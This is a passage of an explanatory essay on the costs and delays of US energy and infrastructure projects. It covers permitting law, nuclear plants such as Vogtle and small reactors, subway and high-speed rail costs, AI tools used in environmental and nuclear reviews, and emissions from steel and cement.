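Critics also say the law favors the gas industry. Hausfather responds that federal permits matter more for clean energy than for oil and gas. About three-quarters of US oil and nearly nine-tenths of US gas come from private and state land and waters, where federal permits play a small role, while nearly every offshore wind farm is in federal waters. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) defends the exemptions for rewiring power lines and upgrading gas pipelines, which both use existing routes.

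In *BAAJA's Epic Climate Fail*, Stockman (2026) criticizes the law for achieving so little. Even in Rhodium's best case, US emissions in 2040 would be more than 2.1 billion tonnes above the level Stockman thinks is necessary. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promotes BAAJA as a climate law, but it is a weaker argument for rejecting the law unless the alternative was a better one. Hausfather doubted that waiting for the next Congress would produce a better law that could pass.

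Much now depends on the agencies, which have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must also pay to restore their capacity. Deadlines can't speed up reviews if agencies lack the staff to do them. The administration that stopped the wind farms will also carry out the law, and Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects a fight over which projects benefit.

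### AI in environmental review

A full review can run to thousands of pages, and much of the work is finding, reading and summarising documents. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing PermitAI for the US Department of Energy. These tools search past reviews, answer questions about them and sort public comments by topic. The laboratory has also assembled a large database of past reviews, the source of the 34-month and 15-month medians above. Other agencies are trying similar tools, for example to check whether a project qualifies for a short review.

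The published tests mostly measure how well AI reads documents, rather than how many months it saves. In *RAG vs. Long Context* (2024), Hung Phan and colleagues at the laboratory tested several language models on questions about nine environmental impact statements. The models did better when software first selected the relevant passages than when they received the whole document. They did best on closed questions and worst on those that required solving a problem. Today's models would surely score higher, but a higher score wouldn't show that reviews finish sooner.

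A drop in review times would not prove much either, because officials can shorten reviews by decree. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced it would finish full reviews in about 28 days for projects such as oil wells and coal and uranium mines, but not wind or solar farms. It then approved a uranium mine in Utah after a review of less than two weeks.

Suppose that searching, drafting and sorting comments take 12 of the 34 months in a typical transmission review, and AI makes them ten times faster. The review would take about 23 months, and a ten-year project would take 9.1 years, a speed-up of 1.10. The speed-up would be larger if better analysis also helped developers avoid a bad route at the start, which might have spared SunZia its whole second review.

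BAAJA should make such tools easier to use. Agencies often have trouble searching one another's files now. The act requires them to follow common standards for data and review software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

AI can't shorten a bird survey that has to cover a breeding season, or a public comment period set by law. It also can't settle what a tribe or the military will accept, and landowners and state regulators still have to agree to the route. Opponents can use AI too, and in Britain a service called Objector already uses it to find grounds for objecting to planning applications. BAAJA lets people sue only over issues they raised during public comment, so American groups now have good reason to raise every issue they can think of, and agencies may need AI to keep up.

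## Nuclear power plants

Nuclear fission is as well proven as high-voltage direct current, since the first nuclear plant to supply a grid also started up in 1954. By 2019 fission provided about a fifth of American electricity.

American nuclear reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them, unlike solar panels, which became cheaper. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) compares the construction costs of 107 American plants, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, and estimates a learning rate of −115%. This means the cost of a new plant rose to about 2.15 times its previous level each time the country doubled its total nuclear capacity.

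Costs also rose for each of the four standard designs with the most capacity, so the average was not hiding savings on those designs. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design still differed in some ways, which may explain part of the increase.

### Vogtle units 3 and 4

In 2009 Georgia's utility regulator approved two more reactors at Vogtle, where Georgia Power and its partners already ran two. Each would be a 1,117 MW Westinghouse AP1000, which relies on gravity and natural air flow for cooling in an emergency. Nuclear Engineering International describes the original plan, and Fortune (2023) reports the eventual cost.

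| | Plan in 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 starts | 2016 | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 starts | 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost | $14 billion | nearly $35 billion |

The problems started with the design. A US Department of Energy report, as summarised by Fortune, found that work began before the designs were complete. The American Nuclear Society's *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* argues that planners could have predicted the delay when regulators approved an amended version of the AP1000 reactor in December 2011. That version had a stronger outer building because regulators had decided in 2009 that new reactors must withstand an airliner crash.

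Westinghouse planned to save time by assembling much of the structure from prefabricated steel modules. But a factory in Louisiana delivered modules late and with defects, and workers at the site still had to weld them together and fit pipes and cables. Experienced workers were scarce, managers repeatedly set unrealistic schedules, and crews often had to redo faulty work.

Westinghouse had agreed to a fixed price, so the parties fought over who should pay for design changes. A settlement added $754 million to the owners' bill and left Westinghouse as the only construction contractor, according to POWER Magazine. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over the project. The owners of VC Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, abandoned it that year after spending $9 billion.

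Toshiba, which then owned Westinghouse, paid Vogtle's owners $3.7 billion to be released from the fixed-price guarantee. The owners' own share of the cost was about $31 billion, including interest. Delays are expensive because a half-built plant earns nothing while its debt grows. At 6% interest, for example, a $20 billion debt costs $1.2 billion a year.

Vogtle unit 4 was no quicker to build than unit 3, although it should have benefited from the lessons of unit 3 and may have needed less labour. Construction began on unit 3 in March 2013 and on unit 4 that November, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle in-service dates and cost forecast revised*. Each took a little over ten years.

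### Where the extra cost came from

Vogtle continued a trend that had begun decades earlier. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a typical Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of workers, and compared 1976 with 1987. Each account's share of the increase is

contribution = (account's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976) / (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

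For example, if a plant's total cost rose from 100 to 200 and its supervision cost rose from 10 to 30, supervision would account for 20% of the increase.

Indirect costs, which cover work that supports construction, such as engineering, purchasing, supervision and temporary site buildings, accounted for 72% of the actual increase. The reactor design in the comparison stayed the same, so most of the increase came from organising and checking construction.

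Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They used the same logarithmic method as in the solar study but added the amount of material that workers install per hour. Between 1976 and 1987, this rate fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Interviews with workers at the time suggest this happened because they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly due to missing materials or tools, cramped space, and crews getting in each other's way.

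Crews at Vogtle and VC Summer also installed steel three to four times more slowly, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. An estimate that uses the guideline rates will therefore be much too low, even if the design is perfect.

After 1987 the design itself became the larger problem. The AP1000's natural cooling makes emergencies easier to handle, but it needs a gap between the steel shell and the surrounding concrete for air to flow through. Each layer must therefore stand on its own, so the steel became five times as thick. This was the largest single reason for the building's higher cost.

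The containment building accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so these results may not apply to the rest of the plant. They are more likely to apply to other large concrete and steel structures, which are part of the civil works that make up 30–50% of a plant's cost.

### Building times in five countries

Recent projects show how much construction times differ.

| Reactor | Country | Construction began | Started supplying power | Years |
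|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changjiang 3 | China | March 2021 | September 2026 | 5.5 |
| Taipingling 2 | China | October 2020 | August 2026 | 5.8 |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.3 |
| Shin Hanul 1 | South Korea | July 2012 | December 2022 | 10.4 |
| Flamanville 3 | France | December 2007 | December 2024 | 17.0 |
| Hinkley Point C, first unit | Britain | December 2018 | 2029–2031 (2024 forecast) | 10–13 |

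The Chinese dates come from World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026) and Xinhua's *Hualong One nuclear power unit starts operation in south China* (2026). For all but Flamanville, the end date is the start of commercial operation, which can come months after a reactor first sends power to the grid. Planning adds time before construction everywhere. The Chinese government, for example, approved Taipingling's first two units in April 2019, a year and a half before construction of the second began.

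Costs also differ greatly. Flamanville's construction cost rose from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion. The forecast for Hinkley Point C's two reactors rose from £18 billion to between £31 billion and £35 billion in 2015 prices. Estimates for new Chinese reactors are usually about $2–3 per watt. Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* puts Vogtle above $15 per watt. That figure seems to include interest, since $35 billion divided by 2,234 MW is $15.70 per watt. Comparing it with a construction cost alone therefore exaggerates the difference. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that hardly anyone has independently checked Chinese or South Korean costs.

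China has cheaper labour and state-owned companies that can borrow cheaply, and it has kept building reactors. Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* reports that China has had more reactors under construction than any other country for 19 years in a row, while the United States had none in early 2026. Chinese welders and pump manufacturers can therefore expect another reactor to work on when they finish one.

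South Korea used to build reactors in about five years, but more recent ones have taken much longer. This is partly because of a scandal over forged safety certificates for components, and partly because the government elected in 2017 wanted to phase out nuclear power.

### Regulation, lost experience and changing designs

Many supporters of nuclear power blame safety regulation for the increase in American nuclear costs. They have good evidence for the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators often issued new rules while plants were under construction. Engineers changed drawings, crews tore out finished work, and managers spent much of their time preparing for inspections. Productivity fell especially sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

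Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on the site. The full effect of regulation is probably larger, because safety rules, such as the requirement to withstand an airliner crash, also influenced the design. But even a large share wouldn't show that the rules were unnecessary, since the estimate doesn't count the accidents they may have prevented.

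Regulation doesn't explain everything. In a survey of workers at six American plants, missing materials and tools caused 27% of unproductive time, which is mostly a management problem. China has its own regulator, and its first AP1000, at Sanmen, still took more than nine years to build. China now takes less than six years to finish reactors of a design it has built repeatedly.

Lost experience is a good explanation for the high cost of recent Western projects. France, Britain and the United States had all gone many years without starting to build a reactor, so skilled workers had retired and suppliers had left the business. But it can't explain the earlier cost increase, which happened while American companies had dozens of reactors under construction.

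Changing designs may help explain the costs in both periods. In the 1970s and 1980s the drawings changed during construction, and at Vogtle the builders started with a new, unfinished design. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite an earlier study in which standardisation lowered costs in the United States and France, while new designs raised them.

These causes are hard to separate, because a new rule can change a design and a changed design makes experience less useful. Still, design changes seem to explain the most, and safety rules caused many of them. If so, regulators could help a great deal by keeping the rules stable during construction, even if they stay strict.

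### Faster licences

Governments have so far focused on speeding up approval. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to become more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications within 12 or 18 months. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* compares planned and actual times for recent safety reviews, and World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) gives the review time for Clinch River in Tennessee.

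| Project | Planned review, months | Actual review, months |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale US460, a small reactor design | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, Wyoming | 27 | 18 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | 17–18 | 14 |

In March 2026, TerraPower received the first construction permit for an American commercial reactor in ten years, according to NRC (2026). The reactor uses liquid sodium instead of water as a coolant, so reviewers couldn't simply follow their work on older plants. Finishing the review nine months early was an achievement, although a generous schedule would have made it easier.

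A permit doesn't guarantee that construction will start. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the government-owned utility behind Clinch River, received its permit in September 2026 but had not announced a construction date. It was still negotiating with its partners over who would pay the extra cost of a first-of-a-kind plant. TerraPower lost its construction contractor, Bechtel, the same month.

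The NRC is also rewriting its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse data from reactors tested by the energy and defence departments (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). This could spare companies from proving the same thing twice.

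Other changes are more controversial. The NRC proposes to replace the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counts 27 rulemakings under Trump's order and questions whether the NRC has assessed their combined effect on safety.

The NRC has fewer people to do all this. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, from Congress's audit office, finds that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 it had used neither. If experienced reviewers keep leaving, the agency will struggle to meet the shorter deadlines without making its reviews less thorough.

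A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants. It blamed overlapping regulators and excessive caution, and made 47 recommendations, including a single lead regulator. One of its examples was a set of measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, costing about £700 million. These may be poor value, but they are only about 2% of the plant's cost, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere.

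### Small reactors

Small modular reactors, usually defined as under about 300 MW, are meant to avoid the difficulties of large construction projects. Factories would make most of the parts and crews would assemble them on site. Each reactor would also need less money at once, so a delay would be less likely to bankrupt the company building it.

Small reactors aren't especially new; navies have used them since the 1950s. The BWRX-300 planned for Clinch River is based on a larger design that the NRC had already approved but nobody had built. The invention is mainly in how small reactors are produced, and it is meant to solve a deployment problem.

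They give up an advantage of size, however. A reactor with a quarter of the output usually needs more than a quarter of the steel, staff and security. Engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with its output to the power of 0.6. On that assumption, the cost per watt of a 300 MW reactor compared with a 1,117 MW one is

(1,117 / 300)^0.4 ≈ 1.69

or 69% more. Forecasts for small reactors assume learning rates of up to about 10%. At 10%, the cost would match that of the first large reactor after five doublings, at about the 32nd unit. At 5%, it would take more than a thousand. A simpler design could reduce the initial disadvantage, but the example shows why manufacturers need many orders for the same model.

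The first BWRX-300 is under construction at Darlington in Ontario, where the Canadian regulator licensed it in April 2025. World Nuclear News' *Canada's first SMR project* puts the cost of four units, totaling 1,200 MW, at CAD20.9 billion (US$15.1 billion), or about US$12.60 per watt. That is less than Vogtle's $15.70, although the two totals may not cover the same items. It is twice the $6.30 that Vogtle's owners originally expected, without adjusting for inflation. The first unit accounts for about CAD6.1 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *Ontario Begins Construction of First G7 Small Modular Reactor*. The other three would therefore cost at most CAD4.9 billion each, about a fifth less.

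China provides a more direct comparison of building times. At Changjiang, it started building a small reactor, the 125 MW ACP100, in July 2021, four months after starting unit 3, which has about ten times the output. Unit 3 entered commercial operation in September 2026. A month later, the ACP100 was still undergoing tests at operating temperature and pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of Chinese SMR under way* (2026). The smaller reactor has so far saved no time, but it is the first of its design and unit 3 is not, so later ones should be faster to build.

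The AP1000 was also supposed to benefit from factory-made modules, which is another reason for caution about small reactors. Small reactors will avoid Vogtle's problems only if factories deliver good parts on time and the design stays the same from one order to the next.

### AI in nuclear licensing

A licence application contains thousands of pages on how a reactor works and what could go wrong. In a test announced in March 2026, Everstar's AI tool Gordian turned a preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of a licence application in about a day. A team normally needs four to six weeks, according to the Department of Energy (2026), which ran the test with two national laboratories and Microsoft.

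Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the 208 pages were a single chapter for a generic reactor, and that an expert judged them to be what one would expect of a first draft. Gordian found gaps in the source documents that people might have missed, but it sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit from a normal operating range, which is a serious mistake in this kind of document. The one-day figure also doesn't include the expert's time checking the draft, so the saving would be smaller than the comparison suggests.

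The NRC uses AI to find precedents, compare documents and help review requests to raise the output of existing reactors. One of its AI officials said in June 2026 that the technology was shortening reviews. The claim that it saves months comes from the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. This is plausible, but much of the recent improvement has other causes. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) finds that better management and reviewing several parts of an application at once had already cut construction permit reviews by up to eight months. When the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's plant in December 2025, it was still describing its AI tools as pilots and aids for staff.

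Larger savings are still estimates. The Department of Energy cites a study estimating that AI could cut both the writing and the review of applications by up to 50%. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) estimates that a redesigned process using AI would take 65% less time and up to 77% less labour.

TVA applied for its Clinch River permit in May 2025 and, according to Utility Dive, aimed to start the reactor in December 2032, about 91 months later. Cutting the 14-month permit review by 65% would save nine months and make the project 1.11 times as fast. TVA also needs an operating licence, and that review can take up to 36 months but can happen during construction. Speeding it up would save time only if the licence would otherwise arrive after the reactor was finished.

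Licensing took longer at Vogtle, where the NRC took almost four years to approve the application. Halving the review time would have saved about two years, while building unit 3 as quickly as Taipingling 2 would have saved four and a half years and much of the interest.

AI might therefore do more for nuclear power by helping engineers finish a design before construction starts, or by making sure crews have the right parts and enough room to work. If workers lose 75% of their hours, as they did in the old American surveys, reducing that to 50% would double the time they spend building. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that automating much of the concrete work and planning the steel reinforcement better would cut the cost of a containment building by 34%, which would still leave it 30% higher than in 1976.

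## Subways and high-speed railways

Subways need even less invention than reactors. London has run electric trains in deep tunnels since 1890, and Japan has run high-speed trains since 1964. Cities everywhere can buy similar tunnelling machines, rails and signals. If one city pays ten times as much as another for a kilometre of subway, technology is unlikely to be the reason.

The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, collects cost data on urban rail lines. Its *What the data is telling us* covers 1,020 lines or sections of line in 60 countries.

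| Place | What the figure covers | Cost per km |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Second Avenue Subway, first phase | about $2 billion |
| Stockholm | Citybanan, a commuter rail tunnel | $360 million |
| Stockholm | Metro extensions, 2022 forecast | $230 million |
| Istanbul | 13 lines under construction at once | $139 million |
| Italy | Average of 50 metro projects | $120 million |
| World | Average of the whole database | $252 million |

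The Stockholm figures come from the Transit Costs Project's *How Stockholm Builds Infrastructure Cheaply, and Why It's Becoming More Expensive* (2022), and the Italian average comes from its *The Italian Case*. The Istanbul figure comes from Streetsblog NYC's *How Istanbul Builds Subways Cheap and What U.S. Cities Can Learn* (2025) and is converted from miles. The figures account for differences in price levels between countries but use different base years, and the Italian average includes some track above ground. These problems are small compared with the gap between these costs and New York's. Even Italy's most expensive metro section, under the centre of Naples, cost $645 million per kilometre.

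Wages don't explain the gap, since Swedish tunnel miners earn about $90,000 a year. Geology doesn't explain much of it either, because Istanbul builds in an earthquake zone and Rome builds through ancient ruins. In the database, a line's country predicts its cost better than whether the line runs above or below ground.

### Why the Second Avenue Subway cost so much

New York planned a subway under Second Avenue in the 1920s and opened the first phase in 2017. That phase has three new stations and 2.7 km of line, and cost $4.6 billion before adjusting for inflation. The Transit Costs Project compares it with a composite of low-cost projects, mainly in Italy, Istanbul and Sweden, and attributes the difference in cost to five factors.

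| Factor | Multiplies the cost by |
|---|---|
| Oversized stations | 2.06 |
| Custom-made equipment and station interiors | 1.35 |
| Labour | 1.5 |
| Contracts and procurement | 1.85 |
| Design, planning and management | 1.2 |

Together, these factors multiply the cost by about 9.3, though the inputs are rough and the project gives a range of 8 to 12. No single reform would have brought New York's costs down to the low-cost price. With normal-sized stations alone, the city would still have paid about 4.5 times that price, and with normal labour costs alone, about six times.

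Stations accounted for 77% of construction spending. *The New York Case*, by Goldwyn, Levy and Ensari, reports that the new stations are 295 to 485 metres long, although their platforms are 187 metres. In the low-cost cities, stations were usually 3–20% longer than their platforms. Much of the extra space went to staff and machinery. New York City Transit, which runs the trains, wanted a separate room for each maintenance group. It could withhold its approval, and a different branch of the same authority was paying. One engineer asked the researchers, "Why can't the hydraulic guy and track guy share a room?" They were told that each group cleans its own room.

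Some of the extra length was better justified. The longest station had to join an old tunnel and cross a stretch of soft ground. At the other two, builders blasted the station out of the rock through small shafts instead of digging down from the street. This reduced surface disruption but cost 44–61% more per cubic metre.

The labour factor comes from comparing labour's share of construction costs, which is about 25% in the low-cost cities and about 50% in the north-eastern United States. Suppose a job in Sweden costs $25 for labour and $75 for everything else. If everything else costs the same in New York, labour must cost $75 to be half the total, which raises the total from $100 to $150. Higher pay explains at most a quarter of the difference in labour costs. Most of the difference comes from staffing. Each shift on the tunnelling machine employed 46 workers, and people in the industry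 said 30 would have been enough. A light-rail extension in Boston also had one supervisor for every 1.8 workers, when the local norm was one for every 2.5 to 3.

New York's contracts also encouraged high bids. The authority paid a fixed price and made contractors bear the risk of unexpected conditions underground, where pipes and cables are poorly mapped. Contractors charged more to protect themselves, and only two bid for the tunnelling contract. Italy publishes reference prices for individual items of work, so when contractors there find something unexpected underground, both sides already know roughly what the extra work should cost.

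Many American agencies also lack engineers who could challenge a contractor or consultant. Boston's transit agency began the largest project in its history with four to six full-time employees managing it, according to the Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities*. Design and management contracts for the Second Avenue Subway came to 21% of construction costs, compared with 5–10% in France. Milan has had its own engineering company since 1955, and the company now also designs metros for other cities.

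These multipliers are informed estimates based on contracts and interviews. The procurement factor seems the least certain, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have bid under Italian rules. The low-cost cities also use different methods. Istanbul gives contracts to the lowest bidder, which the researchers generally advise against, but still builds cheaply because many experienced companies compete. Stockholm's costs have risen quickly since about 2010. The researchers suspect that its move towards fixed-price contracts and outside consultants is responsible, but they acknowledge that the change is too recent to prove this.

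High costs also limit how much a city builds. The first phase of the Second Avenue Subway cost about $23,000 per expected weekday rider, which was arguably worth it because the line serves one of the most crowded districts in the country. The next phase will cost more than twice as much per rider. At Italian prices, New York could justify lines through much less crowded neighbourhoods.

### California's high-speed line

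California voters approved a high-speed railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles in November 2008. The state expected to spend $33 billion and open the line in 2020. The estimate is now $126.3 billion, according to Railway News' *California High-Speed Rail 2026* (2026), and Daily Bruin's *California's high-speed rail faces rising costs, delays ahead of 2040 debut* (2026) gives 2040 as the new opening date. Railway Age's *CHSRA Issues Draft 2026 Business Plan* reports an estimate of $231.3 billion. The two estimates differ by about three times the original budget.

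The state is building only part of the line, in the flat farmland of the Central Valley. The 171 miles from Merced to Bakersfield should cost $34.76 billion, more than the original budget for the whole railway, before adjusting for inflation. This section should carry its first passengers in 2033. The California High-Speed Rail Authority's *California High-Speed Rail Program Updates* lists 81 miles of finished guideway, the structure that will carry the track, with 38 miles still to complete.

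France built a line of similar length, the 302 km between Tours and Bordeaux, in about five years. Work started in 2012, and trains began running in July 2017. The line cost about €7.8 billion, or €26 million per kilometre, compared with $126 million per kilometre for Merced to Bakersfield. Inflation and differences in what the totals cover explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it. China opened its 1,318 km line from Beijing to Shanghai in 2011, three years after starting construction, for roughly what California had first planned to spend.

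California's problems have been with money, land and management. The state auditor found in 2018 that the rail authority had started construction before it had bought enough land, which caused expensive delays. The authority has also never had enough money to finish. In August 2026, its chief executive acknowledged a shortfall of nearly $10 billion (Dillard, 2026, *High-speed rail CEO in Fresno*). The federal government had withdrawn $4 billion, and CBS News' *What's behind the $4B cut in federal funding for California's high-speed rail?* reports that the state had twice missed deadlines to buy trains.

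The authority also asked the state legislature for new laws it considered necessary to stay on schedule. Most failed in 2026, according to CalMatters' *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026). Governments are therefore still deciding whether to give the project the money and legal powers it needs, 18 years after the vote. Welk (2026), in *Special Report*, puts the cost of the final segment, from Bakersfield to Anaheim, at $50 billion "if built".

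### Is American construction really less productive?

Railways are an extreme case of a wider problem in construction. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, output per worker more than tripled across the US economy between 1948 and 2023, but in construction it was about the same at the end of that period as at the start. Construction output per worker rose until around 1970, then fell by more than 30% by 2020.

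A common objection is that the statistics are wrong because the price index can miss improvements in quality. Statisticians measure real output by dividing construction spending by this index. If both rise sixfold, output appears flat. But if a third of the higher price paid for better buildings, the price of the same quality rose only fourfold and output grew by half.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, test this objection by measuring output in homes instead of dollars. The number of homes built per worker doesn't depend on a price index, and it too has fallen or at best stagnated over several decades. They also find that construction companies have become worse at turning materials into finished output. Both results make it unlikely that bad price data explain the whole decline. Counting homes can still miss improvements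 such as better insulation, and the study is only indirect evidence about subways because building homes differs from building railways.

Goolsbee and Syverson also compare states. In most industries, more productive firms take business from less productive ones, which raises the industry's average productivity. But states with more productive construction sectors haven't gained a larger share of American construction, and may have lost some. Some of this is unavoidable, because buildings have to stand where people want them. Still, the pattern suggests that a better way of building may spread slowly even after somebody has proved it works.

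### Highways and the people who live near them

The US interstate highways allow a more reliable comparison of costs over time, because the states built one kind of road under one national programme for decades. According to Brooks and Liscow's *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, a new mile cost about $8.75 million until 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars.

*Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2023) examines why costs rose. The increase is about as large after allowing for differences in geography, which suggests that it didn't happen because states built the easy miles first. Wages and the price of materials rose too little to explain it. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of the increase, but this doesn't show how they raised costs.

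Brooks and Liscow suggest that citizens gained more power over government decisions. Costs began rising in the early 1970s, just after Congress required environmental reviews and as courts became more willing to hear objections. New roads also became less straight, as *Infrastructure Revolts*, an article on the political science blog Broadstreet, explains. This would be expected if planners were routing them around neighbourhoods and parks whose defenders could now block construction.

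The evidence is suggestive, as Brooks and Liscow say. The new laws applied to the whole country at about the same time as other changes, such as stricter safety standards, so it's hard to separate their effects using a national trend. Richer people may also want quieter roads and be willing to pay taxes for them, even without lawsuits. And higher spending isn't all waste. Early interstates destroyed many city neighbourhoods, often poor and Black ones, and the cost per mile never included that damage.

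Costs have kept rising since then. *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, by Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe, finds that the price of a new lane mile more than doubled between 1984 and 2008. But spending per mile driven fell by 10%, so drivers had little reason to notice the higher price.

### Robots and AI on building sites

Some construction robots are past the pilot stage. Contractors can buy machines that print a floor plan onto bare concrete or drill holes in ceilings, and software that finds mistakes by comparing photographs of a site with the design. In Japan, the builder Kajima has used driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers on the Naruse Dam. These machines do narrow, repetitive jobs, and people still do most of the work on an ordinary site.

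Large solar farms suit robots unusually well because crews lift nearly identical panels onto nearly identical frames thousands of times. In 2024 the power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that does this lifting. AES, which developed the robot, claimed it could cut the time and cost of installation by up to half. The company planned to install 100 MW with it by 2025, about 0.1% of the capacity that American developers planned to add in 2026. Installation labour is only about a tenth of the cost of a large American solar farm, so halving it would make the whole farm about 5% cheaper.

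Faster tunnelling machines would speed up subway tunnelling only modestly, because the machines typically cut rock for only 20–40% of the time and are stopped for maintenance and other work the rest of the time. If a machine cuts for 30% of the time, doubling its cutting speed means the tunnel takes 15% less time. Robots that halved labour costs in New York would help more, reducing construction costs by about a quarter. But the city could get much of that saving by staffing its sites as other cities do. The work rules behind its current staffing could also keep robots out, since some of these rules have survived for generations while labour-saving machines improved.

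AI may be more useful in the office, where it could help agencies map buried pipes, check contractors' prices or adapt a standard station design to a new site. Istanbul's builders already use detailed digital models of their projects. An agency with six employees could use AI to question its consultants far more closely, which would partly make up for its shortage of engineers.

It would still need the authority to act on the answers. The engineers on Second Avenue could see without AI that the stations were too big, but New York City Transit could refuse to approve smaller ones.

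## Steel, cement, aviation fuel and carbon removal

Steel, cement, aviation fuel and carbon removal provide the strongest case against the claim that only deployment is missing. New York could build cheaper subways with methods that other cities already use, but a steelmaker that wants to stop emitting carbon dioxide has no such model to copy, because nobody yet makes near-zero-emission steel from ore at large scale and at an ordinary price.

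### Emissions that come from chemistry

Steelmaking produces about 7% of global carbon emissions, according to Energy Connects' *Sweden’s Stegra Faces Funding Crunch in Echo of Northvolt*. Cement produces about 8%, according to Deutsche Bank's *Concrete reimagined* (2026). Clean electricity alone would remove only a small part of either industry's emissions.

Iron ore contains oxygen, which a steelmaker has to strip out. A blast furnace does this with carbon from coal, and the carbon leaves as carbon dioxide:

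2 Fe₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Fe + 3 CO₂

ArcticToday's *Sweden’s green steel gamble* puts the emissions of this route at 2.2 to 2.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Hydrogen can also strip out the oxygen, and it leaves as water:

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

Melting scrap in an electric furnace skips this step and emits as little as 0.36 tonnes, but the world doesn't have enough scrap to meet demand for steel. For decades, steelmakers have also used natural gas instead of coal, which cuts emissions by roughly half. Hydrogen is less mature. HYBRIT, a Swedish partnership, opened a pilot plant in 2020 and has made more than 5,000 tonnes of iron with hydrogen, according to Vattenfall's *HYBRIT six years of research paves the way*.

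Cement makers heat limestone to turn it into lime, which releases carbon dioxide whatever fuel they burn:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Heating limestone to make cement releases 44% of the rock's weight as carbon dioxide. This reaction causes about 60% of a cement plant's emissions, and burning fuel causes most of the rest. Producers can already replace part of the lime-based material with heated clay, which cuts emissions by up to about 40%. To cut much more, they must capture the carbon dioxide or start from a different rock. Start-ups have tried using other rocks only in small plants.

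Burning a tonne of jet fuel produces 3.16 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Batteries can't replace it on long flights, because jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and a battery pack holds about 0.25. Airlines therefore need a liquid fuel made with carbon from plants, waste or the air. Direct air capture would have to remove whatever emissions remain.

### Stegra's steel plant

Stegra, founded in 2020 as H2 Green Steel, is building a hydrogen-based steel plant at Boden in northern Sweden, where electricity is relatively cheap. In the process described in Stegra's *Green platforms*, a 700 MW electrolyser splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen passes through iron ore in a 145-metre tower and turns it into spongy iron, which an electric furnace melts together with scrap. The mill then casts and rolls the steel while it is still hot. The Swedish Energy Agency's *Stegra (H2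 Green Steel) is granted SEK 1.2 billion in state aid* gives the expected emissions as about 93% lower than those from a blast furnace.

A tonne of iron needs about 54 kg of hydrogen, by the equation above. A good electrolyser uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so each tonne of iron takes 2.7 megawatt-hours. That electricity costs €108 at €40 per megawatt-hour and €216 at €80. Even a perfect electrolyser would need 39.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, only about a fifth less, so cheaper electricity can cut the cost more than a more efficient electrolyser can.

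HYBRIT had already tested the main steps separately. Making them work together is new, according to the Mission Possible Partnership, an industry alliance. Stegra also plans to operate at a much larger scale, making 2.5 million tonnes of steel a year in the first phase, about 500 times HYBRIT's total output of iron.

Customers signed binding contracts of five to seven years for about half of Stegra's first-phase output before the company had built the plant. By November 2025, Stegra had raised about €6.5 billion and the plant was about 60% complete, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Stegra Chairman Sees Current Funding Round Lasting Into 2026* (2025). But the company needed roughly €1 billion more because construction was costing more than planned and state funding was late. Lenders had reason to be nervous, since Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker with similar ambitions, had gone bankrupt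 that year.

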